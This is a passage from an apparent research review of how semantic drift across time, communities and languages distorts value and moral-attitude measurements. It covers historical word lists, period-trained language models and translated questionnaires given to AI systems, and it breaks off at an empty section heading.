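For "slavery", a researcher could check whether "bondage" and "slaveholding" moved in the same direction, then compare only sermons or only parliamentary speeches about the practice. If writers in both periods refer to owning people, and later writers more often call it a sin or a crime, the case for a changed attitude is strong. This comparison doesn't work for "discrimination" because its early uses refer to something else. The researcher would have to search for the words people in the 1820s used for unequal treatment to find out what they thought of it.

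The second row is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a whole family of names could drift together. Linguists have long suggested that words with related meanings tend to change together, and Vylomova and Haslam cite computational support for this "law of parallel change". Explicit judgments are better evidence, although they also contain words that may have drifted, such as "sin".

A change in a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space can't by itself establish a changed attitude. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) reports that Hamilton and colleagues used such changes to measure cultural shifts, and movement in the whole embedding space to measure linguistic drift. But the neighbours of "discrimination" changed because the word acquired a new sense. Records from outside the texts are more useful. The same paper cites Garg and colleagues, who showed that changes in embeddings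 tracked demographic and occupational changes during the twentieth century. For moral attitudes, votes and petitions might serve a similar purpose, though they too reflect who was allowed to take part.

### Word lists that age

A list of moral words can become a less accurate measure of attitudes as the words' meanings widen or narrow. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) counted uses of 304 terms based on the Moral Foundations Dictionary in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. General moral words became rarer until about 1980 and then recovered, while words about harm rose steeply after 1980. Wheeler and colleagues relate the rise to growing concern about suffering. But if harm words also widened to cover milder cases, writers would use them more often even if their concern about any given case stayed the same. This widening, known as concept creep, would then be partly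 a cause of the rise as well as something the rise helps explain.

Wheeler and colleagues split each list of moral terms at random into two halves and compared how often the words in each half were used over time. For fairness, the correlation was −0.82, so one half tended to rise when the other fell, and the list's flat average is therefore almost meaningless. The other five lists gave correlations of at least 0.90, but words can rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to morality. For example, they note that Google Books may contain a growing share of scientific works, which would make many moral words rarer at once.

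HistMoral corrected its version of the dictionary before using it. The dictionary lists "war" as a positive term, under loyalty, so HistMoral moved it to the negative terms. It also removed words such as "clean", "order" and "cry" that often have no moral sense. The reclassification relied on pleasantness ratings from people living today, so it makes the list fit modern English better but may do little to make it fit the English of 1850.

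When seed words change meaning, a word that hasn't changed can appear to move. Suppose that, on a line, the virtue centre lies at −1 and the word of interest at 0 in both periods. In the earlier period, three of the four vice seed words lie at +1, but the fourth has a favourable sense and lies at −1, which puts the vice centre at 0.5. The word of interest is therefore closer to vice than to virtue, and its probability of being a vice is 0.62. In the later period, all four vice seed words lie at +1, and the probability is 0.5. The fall looks like growing approval, although only a seed word has changed.

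Researchers disagree about how best to protect sentiment measurements from semantic drift. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) uses a few seed words chosen for strong and stable sentiment over 150 years and checked in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Hellrich, Buechel and colleagues found in *Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language* (2018) that large modern lists predicted a new set of historical emotion ratings better than small hand-picked ones, even though some entries were outdated. A large list probably works well when its errors point in different directions and cancel out. It offers less protection against concept creep, because the meanings of many harm words may have widened together.

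The same problem is easier to see in lists of hateful words. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) combined nine existing lists into more than 21,000 candidates and reduced them to 19 words with both a neutral and a derogatory sense. They compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. "Snowflake" occurs 10,836 times in the newspapers and "swine" 37,265 times, mostly in connection with weather and farming. A program that flagged every match would mislabel most of these uses as hateful. Franzese and colleagues also warn that modern language models tend to treat today's slurs as if they had always been slurs, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to score historical text.

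All 19 words in HALTT appear to have moved from neutral to offensive, but Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources. Newspaper editors kept most insults out of print, while much of the modern text comes from extremist forums. Shakespeare already used "mongrel" as an insult in *King Lear*, so for that word the old newspapers give a misleading starting point. HALTT also leaves out slurs that communities have reclaimed.

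A researcher can correct a count by estimating how often each word has the listed sense. Suppose "discrimination" occurs 20 times per million words in both the 1820s and the 1990s, but refers to unjust treatment in only 5% of the earlier uses and 90% of the later ones. The uncorrected count shows no change, while the relevant uses rise from 1 to 18 per million. Annotators would have to estimate these shares separately for each word and period. Wheeler and colleagues scaled each of their 304 terms to its own peak, which gave rare words as much weight as common ones, so annotators would have to check the rare words too.

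## Questionnaires put to models trained on texts from past eras

A researcher can give a questionnaire to a language model trained on texts from 1880. Varnum and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such models could stand in for populations no longer available to study. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) quote Varnum and colleagues' hope of reproducing the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings went into a model, and warn that a model of texts may not be a model of the writers' minds. Even a perfect model of those minds would interpret "discriminating" in the sense usual in 1880, so its answer to an item containing that word wouldn't be comparable with a modern model's.

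### One questionnaire for nine centuries

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest early case in *ProgressGym*. They wanted AI systems to learn from the history of moral change, so that widely used systems would not entrench present moral blind spots. To create stand-ins for the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st, they started with Llama 3, a modern general-purpose model, in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters). They continued its training separately on texts from each century, then taught every version to follow instructions using about 3,000 modern question-and-answer pairs.

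Qiu and colleagues put the same 5,104 questions to every model. They drew 1,868 from a collection of moral dilemmas, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire about worldviews, and added variants and new scenarios written by a language model. The answers give each model a score on 19 dimensions, which include rules such as not deceiving, the five moral foundations and four types of worldview. Each score is based on the probability the model assigns to particular answers, averaged over several ways of asking the question. To compare two centuries, the researchers calculated the cosine between the two lists of scores.

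Drift could enter before the models were given any questions. The researchers first told another modern model, Mistral-7B, to repair scanning errors in the historical texts and translate old English and other languages into modern English. Correct translations would reduce drift, because the 15th-century model would learn about old practices under their modern names, but mistranslations put drift into the training data. One published sample, dated 1491, begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". The text appears to be a guide to dying well that William Caxton printed, and in modern spelling the original has "When any of likelihood shall die", meaning anyone who is likely to die. Another sample, dated 1269, is an English version of a Latin allegory about St Francis, so a translator working centuries later chose its words.

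GPT-4 also judged whether each question and its answer options were "timeless", meaning that the exchange could have happened at any time in the past millennium and referred to no particular period, event or technology. This is a reasonable way to exclude questions about aeroplanes, but it does little about drift. The instructions don't ask whether the words had the same sense throughout the millennium, so GPT-4 could read an item in its modern sense and approve it. For example, "A discriminating person is to be admired" would probably pass. The test also seems to have been lenient as a filter for topics. The published examples include a student who has missed a graded assignment, and the statement "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself", although in the 13th century "team" meant a brood of young or a set of draught animals.

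In a separate analysis of the texts themselves, GPT-4 also rated samples for qualities such as religion and democracy, and a statistical model learned to predict its ratings for the rest. Qiu and colleagues report how closely the predictions matched GPT-4's ratings in each century. For religion in the 19th and 21st centuries, the predictions were less accurate than a constant guess. Even where the match was close, it didn't show that GPT-4 had understood a 13th-century text correctly.

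### Why the moral foundations looked stable

Models of distant centuries generally differed more in worldview than models of neighbouring centuries, but all nine models were very similar on moral foundations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that worldviews changed gradually while some basic parts of morality stayed much the same. Gradual change in word meanings, or in the kinds of text that survive, would also tend to produce the pattern in worldviews. The similarity on moral foundations has several explanations that don't involve moral stability.

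One is that the scores are built from probabilities, so none of them is negative, and the cosine between two lists of non-negative numbers tends to be high. Here are two invented models with opposite priorities.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Later model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cosine similarity between the two models' scores is 0.90, but it becomes −1 if the researcher first subtracts each model's own average, as users of the Schwartz scale do. For a second set of models, Qiu and colleagues reported rescaled similarities and added ordinary Llama 3 as a control, which makes the comparison more informative.

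The models also all started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of modern text, and all received the same modern instruction data. When a user asked the 13th-century model how God and the King are related, its answer was that "in many monarchies" the King is often considered to be appointed by God. A subject of Henry III is unlikely to have generalised about monarchies in this way. If the century's texts changed the model only slightly, its answers would resemble those of the models for neighbouring centuries whatever people in that century believed, and any response bias in Llama 3 would make the answers even more alike. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and they list the effectiveness of "historical value injection" among the project's weaknesses.

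So ProgressGym gives little evidence about whether moral foundations were stable. Semantic drift may have affected its results less than it would affect those of better historical models, because its models probably interpret the items in much the same modern way. But some of the project's algorithms extend the trend in the answers into a later century and train a model to match. If the trend on an item came from a change in a word's meaning, such an algorithm would treat that change as moral progress.

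### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have since avoided the shared modern origin by training from scratch. This table compares three of their models with ProgressGym's.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Later tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressGym | 8 and 70 billion | Modern text, then one century's | Modern questions and answers |
| talkie | 13 billion | English before 1931 | Period manuals, then feedback from a modern model |
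| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English, 1700–1913 | Replies limited to words from period sources |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | Mostly British texts, 1800–1875 | None reported |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, and a twin with the same design and amount of computation on modern web text. The first model still learned some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which postdate its cutoff, probably from misdated documents or notes added by later editors.

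After this kind of training, a model continues text and still has to learn to answer questions. Levine and colleagues first tuned talkie on questions and answers derived from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. These sources keep out modern chat, but etiquette manuals also teach what is proper, so they could make the model stricter about manners than most writers of 1930 were. Next, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judged talkie's replies, and further training favoured the ones it preferred. Finally, talkie learned from conversations with another Claude model. Levine and colleagues say that such feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic, and that an earlier version spoke in listicles afterwards. The feedback could also shift word senses. If the judge takes "discriminating" to mean prejudiced, it may mark down a reply that uses the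 word as praise.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Each reply in their tuning data may contain only words found in a particular passage from before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A program discards any reply that breaks this rule. This keeps out new words, but the program can't detect an old word used in a new sense, because the spelling is the same.

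Luo and colleagues also asked the model to define nine words whose meanings had changed during the Industrial Revolution, a test that anyone could run before giving such a model a questionnaire. For "train", "wheel", "traffic" and "gear", it gave senses connected with industry or railways. For the other five, it gave earlier senses: a "coach" was a horse-drawn vehicle, and "matches" had nothing to do with lighting a fire. The researchers caution that a different prompt might have produced a different sense. The mixture is still informative, because the label "1913" refers only to the end of the training text. Most of that text dates from the 19th century, so the model may interpret an item as a reader would have several decades before 1913.

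Luo and colleagues also tested the effects of topic and wording on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. They first removed the questions on modern topics, which did not significantly change most models' scores. They then had Claude rewrite questions in older prose, changing "baking cookies", for instance, to "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Wording mattered more than topic, even though the rewriting was meant to leave the difficulty unchanged. A value questionnaire filtered for "timeless" topics but written in modern phrasing may therefore still be easier for a modern model to understand than for a historical one.

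In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) drew a line from "virtue" to "commerce" in the embedding spaces of the 1800–1875 model and a modern BERT, and measured where "value" fell on each line. In the 1800–1875 model, "value" lay 11.5 units further from "virtue" and closer to "commerce" than in the modern BERT. If the difference is real, it could affect questionnaire items such as the one that calls chastity "an important and valuable virtue".

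The difference between the two models may not be real, or may not be a change of meaning. The models have different designs, so their distances may not be on the same scale. Doubling every coordinate in a space would double the distances without changing any relation between words. The corpus is also skewed toward parliamentary and legal documents, which make up 37% of it and where "value" probably refers to rents and goods much more often than it does in novels or sermons. Comparing two models with the same design and a similar mix of training documents would be more convincing.

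### Twelve questions for a model of 1930

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, put survey questions to talkie as part of a study of people. They randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talkie or to GPT-5.5, a current model. Participants chatted with their model and tried to predict how it would complete four sentences about contested moral matters. Before and after, they rated how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Among participants who chatted with talkie, the average rating for people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. In the GPT-5.5 group, it fell from 5.54 to 5.39.

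This shows that the encounter changed how people saw the past, but it doesn't measure the values of 1930. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed.

The way the researchers prepared the items is more useful for the study of drift, because they took unusual care over wording. They began with about 420 old survey questions, mostly from Gallup polls, and 44 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. They kept questions that a reader in 1930 and a reader today would both understand, and they excluded explicit moral vocabulary from the sentence openings that the model had to complete. A 1969 poll had asked whether it was wrong for a man and a woman to have relations before marriage. The new opening named only the act, and the model had to supply a verdict and a reason. This resembles Chalmers's method of barring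 the disputed word, except that the moral word moves from the question to the answer.

Trial runs exposed misreadings that a filter for topics would have missed. When the stem was "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", talkie answered as if it were about childbirth, so the researchers changed the wording to "deliberately end a pregnancy". They also replaced "the birth control movement", which named an organised campaign in 1936, with a description of couples limiting the number of their children. Some risk of misreading remains. For example, "to have relations" could suggest relatives or business dealings to a reader from an earlier era. But the model has to give a reason for its verdict, so a researcher can often see which question it answered.

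Moving the moral word into the answer means that someone has to interpret it. Talkie's reference answer on marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". That could be a moral condemnation or a prediction about how such marriages turn out, and the person interpreting it may rely on modern expectations of what a writer of 1930 must have meant.

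The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve items. Most of the items name an act that is hard to misunderstand, such as a married woman taking a paying job, so drift is unlikely to explain all ten disagreements. But the comparison reflects more than a difference in era. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, and the researchers had to restrict it to two possible verdicts. One appendix also describes the talkie model used in the experiment as instruction-tuned, while another describes it as untuned, so it is unclear how much modern feedback had shaped its answers.

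Opinion polls started too late to be a reliable check on talkie's answers. Gallup's archive begins in 1935 and the General Social Survey in 1972, and some of the questions were worded decades after the model's cutoff. Talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items, while guessing would be expected to match four. Even perfect agreement could have been misleading, because people polled in 1969 had lived through four decades missing from talkie's training text.

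### Modern models in period costume

Telling a modern model to answer as someone from 1880 worked badly in 2025, though it would be much cheaper than training a model on period texts. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the 21st century, even after GPT-4o had received 20 examples of period writing. Continuations from a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 came far closer to the right period.

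Answers from the fine-tuned model (one trained further on a modest set of examples) fooled the program but usually did not fool the experts. In a second experiment, the experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real book. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% and GPT-4o's 10%. Judging whether a single answer was plausible or anachronistic was harder. The raters often needed to do research, and they faced questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

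Newer models imitate period style much better than older ones. The Chronologic benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each must be answered as a particular kind of writer would have answered it, because people of the same date disagreed. For example, an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 credited Indians with bringing Western education to India, while a colonial commission had credited the British official Macaulay. GPT-4o's answers sounded about 79 years too modern on average, but those of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, missed the target date by four years.

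The content of the models' answers is less convincing. On questions that require a passage suited to a given writer, the best model scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate the differences between past and present. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where real ones would not, and the women can be absurdly pious. This exaggeration would bias the results of a value questionnaire, since a caricature of a Victorian woman would presumably score too high on purity and authority. A researcher might then overestimate how much values have changed since 1880. This error is distinct from semantic drift, because it could occur even if the model used every word in its Victorian sense.

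### Modern judges of old text

Modern models can also score what people of the past wrote. An audit by Creanga and Dinu (2026), *Who Warmed the Archives?*, gives reason for caution, although it concerns weather rather than values. They gave six language models 702 quotations from old chronicles, newspapers and records, mostly in German and dated between 1500 and 2000. They asked the models to estimate how warm or cold the month had been on a scale from −3 to +3, and compared the estimates with those of climate historians.

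All six models' estimates tended to be too cold for quotations from before 1800 and too warm for later ones. The error rose by between 0.13 and 0.34 points per century, depending on the model. At the highest rate, that is 1.7 points over five centuries, a large shift on such a scale, though the trend explains at most about 5% of the variation in individual errors. Creanga and Dinu removed explicit dates and repeated the test with four of the models, and the trend hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the models apply a present-day assumption to the text instead of inferring its period. However, the quotations kept their old spelling, which could have revealed their rough age.

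On a set of 20th-century quotations, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models audited, correlated with the historians' index as well as a simple word-counting method did (0.32), but its average error was nearly twice as large. In a study of values, a scorer with this kind of error might rank letters from one decade fairly well and still produce a false trend across centuries. In measurement invariance terms, its intercept changes with the date of the text. Semantic drift is one possible cause, since a phrase that once described a harsh winter may suggest a milder one today, but the audit didn't separate drift from other causes.

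Human experts can't simply serve as the standard instead. Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked two literary scholars to distinguish Victorian prose from TimeCapsule's imitations, and the scholars mistook nearly half of the genuine excerpts for machine output. One attributed a Dickens passage to the machine because it contained "brick-and-mortar", which he believed was an expression from the 1990s.

### Differences that are not drift

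If talkie and a current model disagree about whether obedience matters, a researcher has to consider how else the two models differ before attributing the disagreement to a change in a word's meaning or a change in values.

The most basic difference is who wrote the training text. Books and official records came disproportionately from educated men, and libraries kept some kinds of writing more carefully than others. In TimeCapsule's corpus, "he", "him" and "his" occur five times as often as the feminine pronouns. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Harvard's library collections. Web corpora are also biased, but towards a different set of people. A difference in answers about obedience could therefore reflect the difference between members of Parliament and people who post online, which might have been almost as large if both groups had written in the same year. The mix of writers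 also affects word meanings, so variation between communities can look like drift over time.

Scanning errors add noise. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Transcription errors probably most affect how well the model learns rare words, such as "chastity", because it sees fewer clean examples of them. If its answers to an item about chastity then depend less on its other preferences, the item will seem to have drifted in meaning.

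Small models may not understand the questions. Luo and colleagues measured 26% accuracy for a version of TimeCapsule on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%. When prompted with "computer", the model wrote about an enlarged lung "infiltrated with pus". Writers of the time already used "computer" for a person who calculates, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret the output as Victorian reasoning that runs from calculation through mortality statistics to disease. It seems more likely that a weak model given an unfamiliar prompt produced medical prose because such prose makes up 7% of its documents.

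Tuning can affect a model's score more than the date of its training text does. Underwood and colleagues tested talkie and its web-trained twin on Chronologic by checking which of several answers each model rated most probable. On questions about knowledge and inference, untuned talkie chose correctly 44% of the time and the untuned twin 34%. Tuning lowered talkie's score to 25%, a drop of 19 points, which is about twice the 10-point gap between the untuned models. On questions that ask for a missing phrase or sentence, the date of the text mattered more: the twins differed by 21 points, and tuning lowered the score by only two. A tuned historical model and an untuned modern one could therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with the period of their training text.

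The twin is valuable for a controlled comparison because it matches its counterpart in size and design, but it learned from different writers and cleaner text. There is also only one such pair, and an invariance test needs many respondents on each side. Other historical models can't easily serve as the additional respondents, because they differ in size and cutoff date, and some share sources.

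## Dialects, subcultures and languages

People who write in the same year can also give one word different meanings if they belong to different communities. When two communities share a language, a researcher can give both the same questionnaire word for word, so drift enters only when respondents read it. When they speak different languages, a translator has to replace every word and try to keep its meaning. Evidence about shared wording comes mostly from human-written texts, while studies of language models mostly compare translations.

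### Shared wording

Del Tredici and Fernández (2018), in *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice*, compared how people used ordinary words in six Reddit forums. Three were about programming and three were about football (one general, one for Liverpool fans and one for Manchester United fans). For each subject, they trained a single embedding model in which a word has a component shared by all the forums and a component specific to each. As with temporal referencing, this puts every version of a word in the same space, so they don't need to be aligned afterwards. A random sample of posts from across Reddit represented general usage.

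A few words had shifted strongly, but most had shifted little or not at all. Football fans as a group differed more from general usage than any one football forum differed from the others. To test whether the shifts had practical effects, Del Tredici and Fernández had small language models predict the word after each target word, then replaced the target's vector with one from another community. For the ten football words that had shifted most, the general vector raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a median of 40%. A vector from another football forum raised it by only 2%. Results for single forums were mixed. Swapping vectors raised perplexity by 56% for the Manchester United forum's most distinctive words and by 6% for stable words, but in the general football and programming forums it raised perplexity no more for distinctive words than for stable ones.

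This is fairly encouraging for comparing subcultures. Football fans, for example, use "box" differently, presumably for the penalty area, but no familiar value item depends on that word. If two groups differ on only a few words, most items can serve as anchors, and the drifted ones should stand out. But Del Tredici and Fernández looked at all common words, and value words may be less stable than most.

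In *Words are Malleable*, Azarbonyad, Arkut and colleagues (2017) built separate embeddings from the speeches of Conservative and Labour members of the British House of Commons, and found that abstract words were more likely than concrete ones to differ between groups. In speeches from the 1980s and 1990, Conservatives used "democracy" mostly in connection with unity, while Labour members connected it with freedom and social justice. The parties also used "moral" differently, and its use changed within each party, moving from philosophical contexts towards liberal ones in Labour speeches and from spiritual contexts towards religious ones in Conservative speeches.

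Azarbonyad and colleagues aligned the two parties' embeddings using 813 very common words as anchors. Most were function words such as "the", whose meaning shouldn't depend on politics. One measure built on this alignment is flawed as published. It maps a word's vector into the other party's space and back, then compares the result with the original vector, so the other party's use of the word never enters the comparison. A second measure avoids this problem by checking whether a word has the same neighbours in both spaces. They got their best results by combining the two approaches.

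Measuring context, even perfectly, wouldn't show that the parties mean different things by "democracy". A Conservative who says that democracy unites the nation and a Labour member who says that it brings social justice may both be talking about free elections and disagreeing about their benefits. The World Values Survey respondents who count military rule as essential to democracy are better evidence of a difference in meaning, because their answer is hard to explain as a different opinion about elections.

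Questionnaires given to different communities within one country raise the same problem. *The Moral Foundations Hypothesis Does Not Replicate Well in Black Samples* (Davis, Rice and colleagues, 2016) reports that political conservatism was less strongly linked to loyalty, authority and purity among Black Americans than among white Americans. Some items may have meant different things to the two groups. The groups may also have understood "conservative" differently when describing their own politics. Or they may have understood every word alike, and moral views may have influenced politics less in one group. The weaker correlation is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't establish that word meanings differed.

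### Questions in dialect

Rewriting a question in a dialect changes some of its words and constructions, and it also gives a language model information about the person asking. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, gave then-current language models statements in African American English and standard American English and had them describe the speaker. The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, even when the two versions of a statement had the same meaning. In hypothetical trials, they also chose conviction and the death penalty more often for speakers of African American English.

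That experiment measured how models judge a speaker, not how they understand the speaker's words. Suppose a researcher rewrites a portrait from the Schwartz questionnaire as "She be helping people." In African American English, this use of "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means she regularly helps people. A model that takes it to mean "she is helping people at the moment" has misread the item. Another model may understand it correctly and still rate the woman as unlike itself because it associates speakers of the dialect with unfavourable traits. Both models would score lower on benevolence, but only the first model's score would reflect a difference in meaning.

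The researcher could ask each model to restate the sentence in standard English, which should expose a misreading. The researcher could also keep the questionnaire in standard English and put only an introductory message in dialect. If the score still changed, a misreading of the items couldn't be the cause. But value questionnaires in dialect seem to be rare, so there is little evidence about how large either effect would be.

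### Translated questionnaires

Even a correct translation can change how a model answers. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 21 psychological scales to six models in English and seven other languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. The ordinary Arabic word for God, *Allah*, occurs very often in religious writing, so a model may read an item containing it as more devout than the English version. The model may also have learned from Arabic writers who were more religious on average than English ones. The scores alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the word and how much from the writers' values.

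Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did more to separate language from wording. They gave five models the 62 items of the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, using the test's official versions. They asked each item in a fresh conversation and repeated the whole questionnaire four times. These are the average positions on the economic axis, where lower numbers are further left.

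| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All five models are on the left in every language, but their ranking changes. On each axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models change order between English and another language. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking is almost useless for predicting the ranking in Spanish or French.

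Some of these reversals mean little because the models are nearly tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, differ by only 0.064 points on the English social axis. But near ties don't explain the Spanish economic ranking. All four reversals there come from Mistral Large, which moves from furthest right in English to furthest left in Spanish while the other four models keep their order. The shift is 1.72 points, about seven times its standard deviation across the four repetitions.

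Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the official Spanish version for items whose meaning had changed, and flagged ten. Those ten items, 16% of the questionnaire, contributed 17% of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, little more than their share. The four robust Spanish–English differences, those that didn't depend on which items happened to be in the questionnaire, kept their direction when the researchers dropped the flagged items. This is the study's most direct evidence about meaning, and it suggests that obvious changes in the translated items were not the main cause of the differences between the two languages.

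The researchers also had DeepL, a machine translation system, produce new Spanish and French versions. It worded 55 of the 62 items differently in Spanish, but the models' answers hardly changed. Across all pairs of languages, 12 of the 13 robust differences remained. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish, which fell from 1.72 to 1.19 points.

Agreement between two translations is good evidence against a translator's mistake, but weaker evidence against semantic drift. Almost any translator would turn the English political term "liberal" into the French *libéral*, yet the word usually suggests the left in the United States and often suggests support for free markets in France. A second translation would contain the same word and give the same result. An auditor who treated the two words as equivalent could also miss the difference.

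Levy Yeyati and colleagues then reworded the questionnaire within each language by translating it into German and back. In English, this moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, compared with an average difference of 0.8 points between English and Spanish on that axis. They collected the two sets of English answers in separate sessions, which may account for part of the change, but rewording a questionnaire can evidently matter as much as translating it. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift between English and Spanish disappeared when they reworded both versions. Its shift on the social axis between English and French stayed between 3.5 and 4.2 points in the official, machine-translated and reworded versions, so the wording of any one version cannot easily explain it.

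A different political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but not always for the same models. Only Mistral Large moved left in Spanish on both tests. If Spanish simply brought out a more left-wing or right-wing disposition in each model, the results of the two tests should have been more similar.

Giving the models political identities changed the results again. Qwen-2.5's answers showed no robust differences between languages when it had no identity, but some appeared when it answered as a supporter of one of several Argentine political movements. One of these identities was *radical*, which in Argentina can refer to a supporter of the Radical Civic Union, a long-established mainstream party, but in English usually suggests an extremist. Levy Yeyati and colleagues left identities out of their main test because the same label can have different associations in different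 languages.

### Why some studies find stable answers

Didenko and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about rankings with GYROval, the benchmark that asks models to choose between two reasonable actions. They tested eleven of their twenty models in both English and Russian. Switching from English to Russian moved a model's score by only about 3% of the scale on one axis and 4% on the other. The larger swings, of more than a fifth of the scale, came from changes of role and topic. The models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf.

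*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) also found few differences between languages. According to the summary by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the study gave six models 239 policy statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from websites that help voters choose a party. Overall differences were negligible, but differences were significant on a few issues, including stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

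Much of the conflict between the Political Compass study and GYROval comes from how far apart the models were to begin with. The axes of the Political Compass run from −10 to 10, so an average shift of 0.8 points is 4% of the scale. This table compares the two studies on that basis. The rank correlations for the Political Compass are calculated from the coordinates that Levy Yeyati and colleagues published.

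| | Political Compass, English and Spanish | GYROval, English and Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a model's shift | 4% of the scale on both axes | 3% and 4% of the scale |
| Distance between the extreme models in English | 7% and 11% of the scale | 29% of the scale, all twenty models |
| Rank correlation between the languages | 0.0 and 0.3 | 0.90 and 0.79 |

The average shifts are almost the same size. The models were so close together on the Political Compass that such shifts could reorder them, but they were much further apart in GYROval. A stable ranking therefore doesn't mean that language affected the answers less. The models' spacing can't explain everything, though. In French, the average shifts on the Political Compass were about 1.8 and 2.0 points (9% and 10% of the scale), largely because of GPT-3.5.

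The type of question may also matter. In an earlier study, Didenko and colleagues used brief attitude questions without a detailed situation, and language often changed a model's answers more than switching models did. They attribute the smaller effect in GYROval mainly to its scenarios. This would make sense if semantic drift contributed to the earlier result, because a slogan about freedom depends heavily on one abstract word, whereas a story about whether a father should let his daughter choose her own degree contains several clues to what is at stake. However, the two studies also used different theories of values and different sets of models, which could explain some of the difference.

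Some of GYROval's stability could also come from response bias. In 129 of the 141 items where an automatic check could identify the option that counted as emancipative or secular, that option was the second of the two. The options were in the same order in both languages, so a model that tends to choose the second option would score high in English and Russian however it interpreted the scenarios. Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the details.

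The Russian translation may also have a few faulty items. Five of the 225 items have unusual lengths, and one of these has only 31% as many words as its English original, so it has probably lost some content. These five can't have had much effect on the averages, but they would matter to a researcher looking for drift in particular items.

Weeber and colleagues' results may depend on which models they kept. They began with fifteen and used only the six that answered consistently enough. In the Political Compass study, GPT-3.5 was the least consistent when the researchers reworded the items, and its results also changed most between languages. A study that screens out such models will tend to find smaller differences.

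Averaging can also hide differences between models. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, while Mistral Large scored 1.7 points further left. Because shifts in opposite directions cancel out, the average across all five models was only 0.05 points, even though the typical shift was 0.8. Researchers can use the average to check whether a language pushes all models in one direction, but they need the typical shift to judge whether a model's English score predicts its Spanish score.

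The choice of languages probably matters less here than one might expect, since both studies used closely related European languages and had three in common. A broader range could produce larger effects. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin that gave fifteen models machine-translated versions of the Political Compass in 33 languages. Changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as assigning it different nationalities did. Because all the versions were machine translations, this result combines the effects of language and translation errors.

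### Item-level tests across languages

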